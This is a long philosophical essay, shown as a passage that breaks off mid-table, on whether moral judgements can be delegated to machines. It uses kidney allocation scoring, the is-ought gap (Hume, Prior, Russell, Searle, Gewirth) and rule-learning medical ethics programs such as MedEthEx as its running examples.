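# Whether moral judgements can be delegated to machines, and whether a machine's ethics are only its programmer's

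## What is handed over when a machine makes a moral judgement?

A moral judgement is a judgement about what is good, right or owed to somebody. Since the first computers, people have asked whether a machine could make such judgements, usually mixing two questions. The first is whether people can delegate moral judgements to a machine. Delegating a decision means giving the machine the authority to make it, which is different from the machine being able to make it well. The second is whether a machine can have any ethics beyond its programmer's. Philosophers were already arguing about both questions in the 1970s, when computers played checkers and advised on antibiotics. Two research fields have since taken up these questions. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish machine ethics, which tries to build explicit moral reasoning into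 machines, from value alignment, which relies on human feedback to make machines behave acceptably.

Suppose a hospital has one donor kidney and two patients who need it, and a computer ranks them. This is similar to real practice in the United States. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules there for distributing donor organs, and it gives every adult on the kidney waiting list a computed score for expected survival after a transplant. OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) Score* (2025) calculates the score for several sample candidates, two of whom can stand in for the hospital's patients. The older is 52, has no diabetes and has not started dialysis, the treatment that filters the blood when the kidneys fail. The younger is 22, has type 1 diabetes, has spent almost seven years on dialysis and has had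 a transplant before.

### Predicting, applying and choosing

The computer's first job is to predict a fact: how long each patient would live with the kidney. The formula adds up four things (age above 25, diabetes, years on dialysis, any earlier transplant), and a higher total means a shorter expected life. For the older patient almost everything comes from age:

0.047 × (52.88 − 25) + 0.130 = 1.440

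The 0.130 is a fixed amount for people not yet on dialysis. The younger patient gets no points for age, but diabetes adds 1.262, the earlier transplant 0.161 and the years on dialysis 0.446, for a total of 1.869. OPTN then converts each total into a percentile among candidates on the national waiting list. The older patient scores 18% and the younger 32%. A score of 18% means that about 18% of candidates have a longer expected survival.

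Analysts fitted the formula to the survival times of past recipients, and they measure its accuracy by how often it ranks patients in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The formula reaches 0.69, and a model with every available factor reaches only about 0.72. OPTN warns that the score separates patients at opposite ends of the range better than it separates two who are clinically alike. It is therefore fairly weak evidence about whether a patient at 18% or one at 32% will live longer.

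Applying a given value to the prediction is a separate task. Under the American rule, candidates with scores of 20% or less get priority for the kidneys that doctors expect to last longest, roughly the best fifth. If the hospital's kidney is one of those, the 52-year-old goes ahead of the 22-year-old. For all other kidneys, the survival score is not used, and candidates get points for waiting time, tissue match and other factors. The younger patient's seven years on dialysis lower her priority under the first rule because they suggest a shorter life, but raise it under the second because waiting gives her a stronger claim to a kidney.

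Somebody had to decide which of these ways of counting should govern which kidneys, and that meant choosing values. The survival rule is meant to get the most years of life from each donated organ, but other aims compete with this one. When OPTN began to design a single score that would combine them all, it asked people connected with transplantation to compare priorities in pairs, on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports the answers of 431 participants, about two thirds of them professionals at transplant hospitals and a tenth of them patients. Overall, participants gave the most weight to medical urgency and the least to living near the donor hospital, though the weights differed noticeably between groups. They put children ahead of the candidates with the best survival match. One participant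 thought that someone who had earlier given away a kidney was "most deserving of all on the waiting list", a claim that survival data can neither support nor refute.

The jobs are harder to separate in a working system than in theory. OPTN's committee limited the survival formula to four factors for simplicity and transparency, so those values shaped the prediction. The glossary in OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update* separates weights, which set how much each attribute matters relative to the others, from rating scales, which set how much preference a candidate gets within one attribute. OPTN builds rating scales from clinical data, but somebody must still decide whether a tenth year of waiting should count for as much as the first. A participant in Larkin's exercise was making a moral proposal when they suggested that some hard-to-match patients should earn waiting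 time at 1.3 times the normal rate in the second year and 1.6 times after that.

Mistakes in the factual part of a judgement also do moral harm. For years a race-based equation put Black kidney candidates at a disadvantage in waiting time. People could see that these waiting times were wrong without changing their view of who deserves a kidney. OPTN ordered a correction in 2023, and by June 2025 hospitals had adjusted the records of 21,119 candidates, who gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) describes a study by Khazanchi and colleagues that linked the change to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates, with no significant change for other candidates.

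Computers have become very good at showing what a given set of values would lead to. In *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) cut the time needed to simulate a year of kidney allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. They could then try out thousands of policies, and committee members explored the results on a website. The software searches for the policy that best serves several objectives together, but people have to supply the objectives, which takes longer. By January 2025, OPTN had identified ten attributes under five goals and was still working on their weights (OPTN, 2025).

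In this system different people do the three jobs and write down what they did. A language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to produce text and then trained further to behave as its developer wants, can do all three at once when somebody types in two patient descriptions and asks for a choice. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave several models 28 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and general health. Two DeepSeek models picked the younger patient regardless of the other differences. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the lighter drinker regardless of age or health. These models are now old, but the general point still holds. Each pattern amounts to a set of weights for age, drinking and health that no committee had debated. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025) used real clinical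 data instead of made-up patients, and had models select one recipient or rank all the candidates for each kidney.

### Ability, power and the standard of success

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor considers the objection that a computer in the hospital decides nothing and only carries out what people decided earlier. He separates a narrow sense of deciding from a broad one. In the narrow sense, to decide is just to select, as when someone picks a card in a card trick, so a tossed coin could decide who gets the kidney. In the broad sense, deciding includes investigating the possible courses of action, evaluating them, and selecting one on that basis.

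Moor's example of a computer that decides in the broad sense is Arthur Samuel's checkers program. Samuel estimated that a complete search of the game would involve some 10^40 choices of moves, far too many for any machine, so the program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. The score was a polynomial, a weighted sum in which each term stood for a feature of the board. Over many games, some against itself, the program changed the weights and swapped features in and out. It began as a poor player and, by Moor's account, eventually beat a human champion. Moor counts the program's choices as decisions even though its method is arithmetic, since a person could in principle play the same way, only more slowly. He also doesn't think consciousness is essential, since drivers make many decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

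Another objection is that people are the real deciders because they use computers to make decisions. Moor answers that this confuses the ability to decide with the power to decide. Many people may be able to make a US president's decisions, but only one at a time has the authority. Voters give the president that power, but the president still makes the decisions. A hospital can likewise give power to a computer, even one that ranks patients badly, or withhold it from one that ranks them superbly. Moor thinks it matters whether we call the computer a decision maker because "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control", and people who insist that the computer decides nothing may overlook how much control they have given up.

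To find out whether a machine has the ability, we have to know what counts as success. Some decisions have clear standards. A bettor can show skill by repeatedly picking winning horses, without a theory of why they win. Other decisions, such as choosing a career or grading essays, have fuzzy standards, and their results can't be cleanly sorted into right and wrong. Moor argues that justifications matter more in those cases. He points to MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. It used more than 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion or an action, and could explain how it had reached its advice. Experts sometimes disagreed about the right therapy, so there was no perfect standard for checking its advice, but in a preliminary evaluation they found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

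Predicting survival is most like the horse race, because analysts can count how many years patients live, although nobody ever learns how long the patient who was passed over would have lived with that kidney. Applying a fixed rule is also easy to check, by doing the sum again. Choosing the values is the hardest to check, and MYCIN is less help there than it first appears. The experts who judged its advice all wanted to cure the infection and differed only about means, while participants in Larkin's exercise differed about the aim. If a panel accepted 75% of a machine's rankings of priorities, the figure would measure how often the panel agreed with the machine, but the panel could still be wrong. Samuel's program has the same limit as a model for ethics. Its weights improved because games end in wins and losses, and kidney allocation has no equivalent of a win until somebody defines one.

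The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought this line of inquiry misguided. In a passage that Moor quotes, he wrote that computers might reach correct decisions in court or in psychiatry, but always on grounds that no human being should accept, because a machine is an outsider to human concerns. Moor replies that Weizenbaum has mistaken a lack of information for a lack of competence. A foreign doctor may treat a community's illnesses better than any of its members, and a computer that never catches an infection may still have a great deal of information about infections. The reply works well for infections but is less secure for values, because part of the dispute is whether an outsider could become informed about them at all. Moor himself would not let computers choose basic goals and values.

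### Moral premises and moral truth

Someone who wants the younger patient to go first might argue that she has waited longer, and that those who have waited longer should go first. The first claim is a descriptive statement, which is only about how things are. The second is a moral premise, a statement about what is good, right or owed, used as a starting point for reasoning. Many philosophers hold that no moral conclusion follows logically from descriptive statements alone (the is-ought gap). If they are right, the argument needs both claims.

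Philosophers have long disputed whether a moral premise can be true or false, and the answer affects what a machine could get right. Moral realists think it can. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Realism, Moral*, gives their position two parts: people who make moral judgements are claiming to report facts, and some of those claims are true. Some versions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) notes, add that the facts are independent of human thought and practice. This stronger version, which holds that some moral statements are true whatever anyone thinks of them, matters most for machines. Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, compares this with explosives: people cannot make an action right by agreeing that it is right, any more than they can make a bomb safe by agreeing that it is safe. Whether the younger patient suffers on dialysis does depend on her mind, and may matter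 a great deal, but realists hold that nobody's opinion of the ranking makes it right.

Moral realism has three main alternatives. Noncognitivists hold that moral claims do not report facts, and usually take them to express attitudes or commitments. Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims are meant to report facts, but believe that there are no such facts. Others accept that there are moral truths, but hold that people's attitudes or agreements make them true.

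### Copying the programmer and getting it right

Knowing where a machine's values came from does not settle whether they are good. If we assume that the patient who has waited longer ought to get the kidney, a programmer who believes this and writes it into the computer gets a machine that matches the programmer's view and is right. A colleague who believes that only years of survival count, and writes that in instead, gets a machine that matches the colleague's view and is wrong. If the colleague then trains a machine on other people's decisions, and it ends up giving weight to waiting time, it departs from the colleague's view and is right. A bug that made the first programmer's computer ignore waiting time would make it depart from that programmer's view and be wrong.

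Experiments can measure how closely a language model copies human moral judgements without establishing whether those judgements are right. Dickerson and colleagues further trained four models on 132 people's choices about which patient should receive a kidney. One of them, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 58% of held-out human decisions correctly to predicting 77%. Whether that made its judgements morally better depends on whether those people chose well. Disagreement with people doesn't establish that a model is wrong, either. When two patients differed only in how many family members depended on them, most people chose the one with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the one with fewer. That may be a mistake. But a person could also hold that a patient with no family has as strong a claim to a kidney as a parent of two, in which case the majority was wrong too, because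 it let dependents count at all.

Moral realism makes it easy to see that where a machine's ethics came from and whether they are correct are separate questions, but other views can separate them too. If a society's agreements make moral claims true, a programmer can still misread the society. A noncognitivist can criticise the programmer's attitudes and the machine's along with them. For an error theorist, no ranking is morally right, no matter whose values went into it, so copying the programmer's values makes no difference to whether it is right. The two questions become one only if whatever the programmer approves of is right because the programmer approves of it, and that view already faces a problem when two programmers disagree about the kidney.

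## Can a moral conclusion be derived from facts and logic alone?

The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped that people would one day settle their disputes by calculating. He worked on an artificial language, the universal characteristic, whose symbols would replace ordinary words. According to Fishburn and Hughes, in *Leibniz*, it was meant to let people of different nations communicate, and to help scientists write down, discover and prove their results. Leibniz expected that people could use it to answer even moral questions. Two doctors who disagreed about the kidney would write their claims in the symbols and calculate which of them had made a mistake.

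The software developer Stephen Wolfram, in *Computational Law, Symbolic Discourse and the AI Constitution* (2016), thinks a good part of this plan could now work. Contracts and laws already resemble programs, he argues, because they specify what should happen if certain conditions hold. If they were written in a precise enough language, a computer could run them. But he doesn't think a computer could calculate what the rules ought to be. If we told AI systems to make people as happy as possible, we would still have to decide whether to maximise the mean, the median or some other feature of how happiness is distributed.

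The same choice arises in allocating kidneys. Suppose one policy would give three patients 2, 5 and 14 more years of life, and another would give them 4, 6 and 8. The first has the higher mean (7 years against 6), while the second has the higher median (6 against 5) and gives more to the patient who gains least (4 against 2). A computer can calculate these figures, but Wolfram holds that no mathematical derivation or law of nature determines which one we should maximize.

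Wolfram later made a much stronger claim, telling an interviewer, "Ethics is not like mathematics. There's no right answer" (*Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, 2019). But a moral statement could be right even if nobody can derive it. Mathematics is also less different from ethics here than he suggests, because mathematicians derive theorems from axioms and have to get the axioms some other way. In the same interview, Wolfram ruled out a perfect AI moral arbiter on the grounds that history shows people will never all agree on one ethical code. But people can disagree about a question that has a right answer, as they once did about whether the earth moves. The claim that nobody can derive a moral answer from facts is easier to defend, and philosophers have argued for it since the eighteenth century.

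### Hume's "ought" and Poincaré's imperative

David Hume made the point in a well-known passage of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), which Russell quotes in *How to Prove Hume's Law*. Hume had noticed that writers on morality would argue for a while about what is and is not true of God or human affairs, then suddenly switch to what ought and ought not to be. He thought that "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", so these writers should give a reason for the switch. It seemed inconceivable to him that they could deduce the new relation from others entirely different from it.

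Analysts at the hospital could add a hundred more factors to the survival formula and predict each patient's remaining years almost perfectly, but the results would still only describe how long people will live. To conclude who should get the kidney, somebody would have to add the premise that it ought to go to the patient who will live longer.

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré (1917), in *Dernières pensées*, gave a version of the argument that he called purely grammatical. If both premises of an argument are in the indicative, the conclusion will be too. An imperative conclusion, such as "do this", requires at least one imperative premise. The principles of science are all in the indicative, so no combination of them can yield a command. Poincaré concluded that there can be no scientific morality, and also that there can be no immoral science, because scientific principles can neither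 yield a command nor contradict one.

He then considered the usual attempts to get round this. Science may show that a certain way of life degrades people, but someone can answer that they call it progress. A believer may say that we must obey God because God is all-powerful, but someone can answer that it is noble to defy power, as Prometheus did. Even self-interest doesn't work as a starting point, because nobody has proved that people ought to be selfish, and some people aren't.

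Poincaré did allow science to contribute to a moral argument of another form: do this; you cannot do this without doing that; so do that. The American rule for the longest-lasting kidneys fits this form: get the most years of life from each kidney; you cannot do so without giving the longest-lasting ones to the people who will live longest; so give them to those people. Leibniz argued for his method in a similar way in *The True Method*, in about 1677. He claimed that happiness requires confidence about the future, that this confidence requires knowledge, and that knowledge depends on proof, which calls for a method. This argument gives a reason to look for the method only to someone who already wants to be happy.

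Science can also show that two aims do not conflict. If a simulation found that the policy yielding the most years of life also did the most for people who had waited longest, supporters of each aim could stop arguing without either side having proved its premise.

Poincaré's version of the argument works for commands, but many moral claims are not imperatives. "The younger patient ought to get the kidney" is in the indicative, just like "the younger patient has waited longer", and people who make moral statements usually think they are saying something true. For those statements we need another way to specify what cannot follow from what, and finding one is surprisingly hard.

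### Prior's counterexample

The logician Arthur Prior showed why in *The autonomy of ethics* (1960). His best-known example is about tea-drinking in England and whether all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Pigden retells it in *Barriers to Entailment* (2025), a review of a book by Gillian Russell. The argument works just as well with the kidney.

Let P be the descriptive statement "the older patient has started dialysis". Let O be the moral statement "the younger patient ought to get the kidney". The statement "P or O" is true if at least one of its parts is true. Now take an argument that adds O to a fact:

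P
Therefore: P or O

This is valid, which means that the conclusion must be true if the premise is. If the older patient has started dialysis, then any "or" statement with that fact as one of its parts is true, whatever the other part is. Next, take an argument that removes P:

Not-P
P or O
Therefore: O

This is valid too. If at least one of the two is true, and P isn't, then it must be O.

If "P or O" is a moral statement, then the argument from P to "P or O" goes from a descriptive premise to a moral conclusion. If it isn't, then the argument from "P or O" and "not P" to O uses two descriptive premises to conclude that the younger patient ought to get the kidney. Either way, a moral conclusion follows from descriptive statements by elementary logic.

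The hospital could not use either argument to decide anything. If the older patient has started dialysis, "P or O" is true but gives no guidance about who should get the kidney. He hasn't started, so P is false, and "P or O" can be true only if O is true. Anyone who accepts "P or O" while knowing that P is false must already accept O, or some rule that leads to it. Still, Prior had refuted the simple statement of the gap, that no moral statement ever follows from descriptive ones. People who believed in the gap had to define it more carefully.

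One response is to classify mixed statements such as "P or O" as neither moral nor descriptive, and to claim only that purely moral statements never follow from facts. Russell and Greg Restall tried a version of this, but Russell gave it up after the philosopher Peter Vranas criticised it. "P or O" is logically equivalent to "if the older patient has not started dialysis, the younger patient ought to get the kidney". A hospital would have to add this sort of rule to the facts to reach a decision. If the gap doesn't cover such rules, it leaves out much of what Hume's followers wanted to say.

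Pigden had proposed a different repair in 1989. He asked whether an argument's validity depends on what the moral part of its conclusion says. When we infer "P or O" from P, we can replace O with "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs" and the argument is still valid, so O is idle. Pigden proved that any term that appears in the conclusion but not in the premises is idle in this sense. But his proof makes an exception for logical words such as "or" and "not", so he has to deny that "ought" could be a logical word and that the logic of obligation is really logic. Gerhard Schurz found a proof that avoids this problem, though it requires a list of the moral words in advance. Russell objects that defenders and critics of the gap often disagree about which words belong on the list.

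### Russell's repair

Russell's own solution, which she develops at length in *Barriers to Entailment* (2023), is to judge a sentence by whether it could stop being true if the moral standards changed and all the facts stayed the same, rather than by the words in it.

She makes this precise with models. A model contains a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be, and one of them is the actual world. Some of the worlds are "superb", meaning that everything in them is as it ought to be. "It ought to be that A" is true if A holds in every superb world. A norm shift changes which worlds count as superb but keeps all the worlds and all the facts in them.

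A descriptive sentence is one that no norm shift can turn from true to false. "The younger patient has waited longer" is descriptive, because it is about the actual world and has nothing to do with which worlds are superb. A normative sentence is one that some norm shift can turn from true to false. "The younger patient ought to get the kidney" is true if she gets it in every superb world, and becomes false if we shift to a set of superb worlds that includes one where the older patient gets it. With Γ for the premises and φ for the conclusion, Russell proves this:

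A normative conclusion does not follow from descriptive premises unless it is true in every norm shift of every model in which the premises are true.

To prove this, suppose the exception doesn't apply. Then the premises are true in some model, and the conclusion is false in a norm shift of that model. Because the premises are descriptive, they stay true under the norm shift. The shifted model therefore has true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument is invalid.

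Both of Prior's arguments fit the theorem. By Russell's test, "P or O" is normative, because it can become false when P is false and the norms shift. The argument that adds O falls under the exception, because when P is true, no change in the norms can make "P or O" false. In the argument that removes P, the premises taken together already have moral content, so they are not descriptive. If P is false, "P or O" is true only if O is, so a norm shift that makes O false makes that premise false as well.

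The exception also allows some arguments that aren't tricks. Many philosophers believe that "ought" implies "can". If they are right, it follows that nobody ought to do something impossible, as George Mavrodes pointed out in 1964. If no surgeon could transplant a kidney into the older patient, it is not the case that a surgeon ought to. Russell accepts this as a valid step from a fact to a normative conclusion. An impossible operation doesn't happen in any world, so it doesn't happen in any superb one, whichever worlds those are.

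Facts can therefore rule out some duties, but they cannot settle a dispute about values. Suppose one person wants to get the most years from each kidney and another wants to reward waiting. They disagree about which worlds are superb. A normative conclusion that follows from facts alone must be true whichever worlds we choose as superb, so both people could accept it and still disagree.

### Two attempts to cross the gap

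In a review of Russell's book, Christopher John Searle, in *Barriers to Entailment by Gillian Russell* (2024), writes that the debate should now be closed. One of the most famous arguments on the other side comes from another Searle, the American philosopher John Searle. In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), he starts with a man called Jones speaking some words to a man called Smith, and goes on step by step:

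1. Jones said to Smith that he hereby promised to pay him five dollars.
2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
5. Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars.

John Searle adds some factual conditions, such as that Jones was speaking seriously, and assumes that nothing else overrides the obligation. The most important step is from 2 to 3, which he thinks needs no moral premise because "promise" means placing oneself under an obligation. Promises exist because of rules, as goals in football do, and it is a fact that Jones made a promise under the rules of promising.

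The British philosopher R. M. Hare replied that the moral premise is hidden in the rules. We need to know that a community has a rule about keeping promises to understand the word "promise", but we have to accept the rule ourselves to conclude that Jones really ought to pay. Under a duelling code, for example, a man who accepted a challenge placed himself under an obligation to turn up and shoot. A historian can report this correctly and still think that the man ought to have stayed at home. John Searle could answer that the historian is only describing the practice from outside, while people who sincerely talk of promises are taking part in it. But taking part means accepting the practice's rule, which is the moral premise that Hare said was hidden.

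Russell's theorem does not decide between them. We could build the rule into the logic by allowing only models in which people keep their promises in every superb world. Then "Jones ought to pay" would follow from "Jones promised to pay". The theorem would still hold, because every norm shift we still allowed would leave the conclusion true, and so the argument would fall under her exception. The two philosophers disagree about whether the rule belongs to the meaning of a word or is a moral commitment. Hare seems to have the better case. Suppose a surgeon has promised the next kidney to the older patient. The hospital can fully understand what she said and still ask whether a promise like that should count for anything.

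In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Alan Gewirth tried to find a premise that nobody can reject. He begins with a person who acts for some purpose and so treats that purpose as good. Nobody can pursue any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so the person must count these as necessary goods. Gewirth then argues that the person must claim a right to them, because otherwise they would have to accept that other people may take these goods away. The only ground for the claim is that the person is an agent with purposes. Other agents have the same ground, so the person must grant them the same rights or contradict themselves. Gewirth called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency.

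Critics have mostly attacked the step from needing something to having a right to it. The younger patient needs a kidney and will naturally want nobody to stand in her way, but she can want this without claiming that anyone who did would be doing wrong.

David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller used a computer to check the argument in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018). Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a step only if it follows from what the user has stated or proved. Gewirth reasons from the agent's point of view, so they combined a logic of obligation with a logic for words like "I", which refer to different people depending on who is speaking. Isabelle verified that the principle follows from their assumptions.

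They had to write those assumptions down, which makes it easier to see where the moral content comes in. Some spell out what agency involves: people regard their purposes as good, they regard whatever a good purpose requires as good too, and every purpose requires freedom and well-being. Another assumption connects what is good for an agent with what ought to be the case. This one is normative by Russell's test, and it covers the step that critics had attacked. The computer-checked proof shows that anyone who accepts all of the assumptions must accept the principle, which is an achievement for such a long and disputed argument, but it doesn't show that a person who rejects the link between good and ought has made a logical mistake. Even if Gewirth is right, the principle gives both patients the same rights, so the hospital would need something more to choose between them.

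### The halting problem

Isabelle checks arguments that somebody has already worked out. A machine that has to find its own answer to a moral question might search for ever, and *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024) argues that this possibility prevents some machines from being moral agents. The argument relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of telling whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program and every input.

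Passamonti imagines a military drone that has learned three commitments from data: destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. It has decided to strike an airbase and is already on course when civilians gather near the target. The drone must then work out whether a new action would be consistent with all three commitments. If the calculation never ends, the drone will hit the base without having made a new decision. Passamonti argues that Turing's result makes it impossible to build a separate "Moral Checking Machine" that would tell us in advance whether the drone will always reach an answer. He thinks a moral agent must be able to make a new decision in every situation, and that a human operator always would. He leaves open how far the argument applies to machines whose makers give them moral rules directly.

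Turing's result is too narrow to support this argument. It rules out a checker that works for all programs, but engineers can often prove that a particular program will stop. The survival formula only adds four terms, so it always stops. Engineers could also give the drone a time limit and have it turn away if it has no answer by then. In Passamonti's story, the drone strikes by default if it hasn't finished computing, and a designer could change that default. Whether a drone without an answer should strike or turn away is a moral question that the designer can answer beforehand.

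The claim about human operators is also doubtful. Moor replies to objections of this kind that the limits seem to apply to people too. People freeze in emergencies and put off decisions until it is too late, and a hospital committee could still be arguing when the kidney is no longer fit to use. If moral agents had to be certain of always reaching a decision, it is hard to see how any person could qualify. The claim that human minds are not computers and so escape Turing's result would need its own argument, and Passamonti only asserts that the operator would decide.

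Wolfram draws a more modest conclusion from similar mathematics. He argues that for many systems, there is no quicker way to find out what they will do than to run them. So no finite procedure can guarantee that a set of rules for AI systems will never have unintended consequences. This is a good reason to be cautious about any machine that ranks patients, but it applies just as much to committees, whose rules also have unintended consequences.

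### Where the premises come from

Pigden disagrees with people who take Hume's gap to show that moral claims only express feelings, leaving nothing for a person or a machine to know. Russell proved her theorem as one case of a more general result that covers several other gaps. Nobody can deduce a claim about all swans from claims about particular swans, or a claim about tomorrow from claims about yesterday, yet we don't conclude that claims about all swans or about tomorrow are neither true nor false. Deductions of moral claims from facts fail for essentially the same reasons, so their failure gives no more support to the idea that moral claims are neither true nor false.

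We also know a good deal about tomorrow without being able to deduce it, so there might be moral knowledge that nobody can deduce from facts. The comparison is limited, though, because we can check a prediction by waiting until tomorrow, while the hospital has no such simple way to check whether it chose the right patient.

The facts could determine the moral answer even if nobody could deduce it from them. Many philosophers think that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some fact. If two patients were alike in every respect, for instance, one could not have a stronger claim to the kidney than the other. Pigden points out that this is consistent with the gap between facts and moral conclusions. Even if certain facts about the patients make it necessary that the younger one ought to get the kidney, that conclusion does not follow from those facts by logic alone. A computer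 or a doctor could therefore have all the facts, reason perfectly, and still be unable to deduce it.

Hume's argument applies to people as well as machines. A doctor who concludes that the younger patient should go first because she has waited longer relies on a moral premise, just as the computer would. So the gap between facts and moral conclusions cannot explain why doctors would be fit to judge such cases and computers unfit. If there is a difference, it must depend on where people get their moral premises and whether a machine could get them in the same way.

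Poincaré thought that moral premises come from feeling. He compared a morality built only on proofs to a machine with rods and gears but no steam in the boiler. Nobody can prove to us that we should pity the unfortunate, but when we see undeserved suffering, we revolt against it without waiting for an argument. He also admitted that feelings differ. Some people respond most to suffering, some to the good order of society, and some to an ideal of beauty or self-mastery. Feeling can therefore explain how people acquire moral premises, but it can't establish whose premises are right.

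The philosophy teacher Phil Badger, in *The Morality Machine* (2014), looks to reasons instead. He compares moral views with opinions about a film. If two friends disagree about whether liquorice is nice, there is little more to say, but if they disagree about a film, each can point to things the other missed, and one of them may change their mind. He tested the idea on his students by having them write a short constitution of moral principles in order of priority and then apply it to hard cases. The students kept asking to rewrite it for each new case. Badger let them reorder the principles if a case had taught them something, but they had to finish with a single list that applied to all the cases.

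Most of the students came to accept three principles: respect people's deepest commitments, then minimise suffering, then help people to direct their own lives. Some wanted to add a ban on causing suffering, so that nobody could kill one person to save five. Badger asked whether they would let a runaway trolley cut off one man's foot to save the five, and suspected that many people who refused to kill would. The ban would then have to cover only "significant" suffering, and he doubted that a machine could judge what counts as significant. The students' agreement is fairly weak evidence that the three principles are true, since Badger set the rules and argued for this list himself. But the exercise does show that people can reach moral premises without deducing them, by testing principles against cases and revising whichever they find harder to believe.

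If Badger is right about the source, there is no obvious reason why a machine couldn't take part, as long as it can offer reasons and respond to them. If Poincaré is right, a machine could read millions of reports of pity and learn exactly when people feel it, but everything it learned would be in the indicative. It does not follow from "most people would pity the younger patient" that anyone should help her. A person who feels pity already has something that works as an imperative, while a machine without feelings would need its makers to put one in. But people did not choose to be capable of pity either, so getting a premise from outside can't be enough to disqualify the machine.

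## What can a machine work out once it has been given moral premises?

People can write a moral premise into a computer and see what follows, wherever the premise came from. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, started with one that seems well suited to a computer: the right action is the one likely to produce the most pleasure, after subtracting displeasure and counting everyone equally. The user of their program, Jeremy, enters how much each action would please or displease each person, from 2 to −2, and how likely that is, which the program scores as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the results.

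Suppose a doctor enters the kidney case. She thinks a transplant would be very likely (0.8) to bring the older patient great pleasure (2), but only somewhat likely (0.5) to do the same for the younger one, and that either patient would be equally unhappy to miss out. The kidney adds 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 if it goes to the older patient and 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 if it goes to the younger, so Jeremy picks the older patient. The younger patient's seven years on dialysis don't affect the result, because the premise is only about future pleasure.

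The team thought a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person, because it would calculate strictly and impartially. But they rejected the theory because it could allow a doctor to kill one person to save five, and they looked for an alternative with more than one duty.

### Scoring a patient's refusal

The British philosopher W. D. Ross held that people have several prima facie duties, each of which is binding unless a weightier duty overrides it. He listed seven: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. When these duties conflict, Ross said only that we should use our intuition. Anderson and colleagues objected that this lets people favour whichever duty suits them, and they wanted a rule for resolving the conflicts.

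They tried to find one for a single kind of medical dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and isn't under pressure from other people or from things like pain or irrational fear. An expert scores each action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction.

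In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and will probably die of an infection without it. The expert scores it like this:

| | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Difference | −4 | −4 | +3 |

The team labelled "accept" as the right answer, on the grounds that patients should control what happens to their own bodies. They took this and their other labels from the views of the team's ethicist and from a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. There were three more labelled cases:

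- A patient with a virus refuses a drug that would only ease his symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The doctor should accept.
- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. The doctor should try again.
- A patient refuses simple surgery to remove a large growth from his face, which has damaged his career and social life. The doctor thinks he is refusing because he is depressed, and should try again.

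The team's program, MedEthEx, then used inductive logic programming, a method that searches for the simplest rule fitting all the labelled cases. The rule must be true of the better action in every labelled case and never true of the worse one. Let H, B and A be the differences between two actions on harm, benefit and autonomy. MedEthEx learned that the first action is better than the second if at least one of these lines is true:

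A ≥ 3
H ≥ −1 and B ≥ −3 and A ≥ −1
H ≥ 1 and A ≥ −2
B ≥ 3 and A ≥ −2

In the antibiotic case, A is 3 when we compare accepting with trying again, so the first line is true and accepting is better. When we compare them the other way round, A is −3, which is too low to satisfy any of the lines. The rule is that a doctor should try again if the patient's refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a great benefit. Otherwise the doctor should accept the refusal.

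The rule also covers new cases. Suppose the younger patient refuses a transplant because of a false rumour that the hospital's kidneys are infected. Comparing trying again with accepting her refusal gives H = 4, B = 4 and A = −2. These values make the rule's third line true, so the doctor should try again. If she refuses because of a settled religious belief, the doctor should accept her decision.

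### How much the program added

People supplied the duties, the scores and the labels, and the program supplied a rule for resolving conflicts between the duties. We can work out how much of the rule was already in the labels. There are two possible levels of autonomy, three of harm and three of benefit, which makes 18 cases. The antibiotic case settles nine of them: if a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, the doctor should also accept one with less at stake. In the other nine, the refusal is not fully autonomous:

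| | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Great benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Accept (follows) | Accept (labelled) | Try again (labelled) |
| Some harm | Try again (guess) | Try again (labelled) | Try again (follows) |
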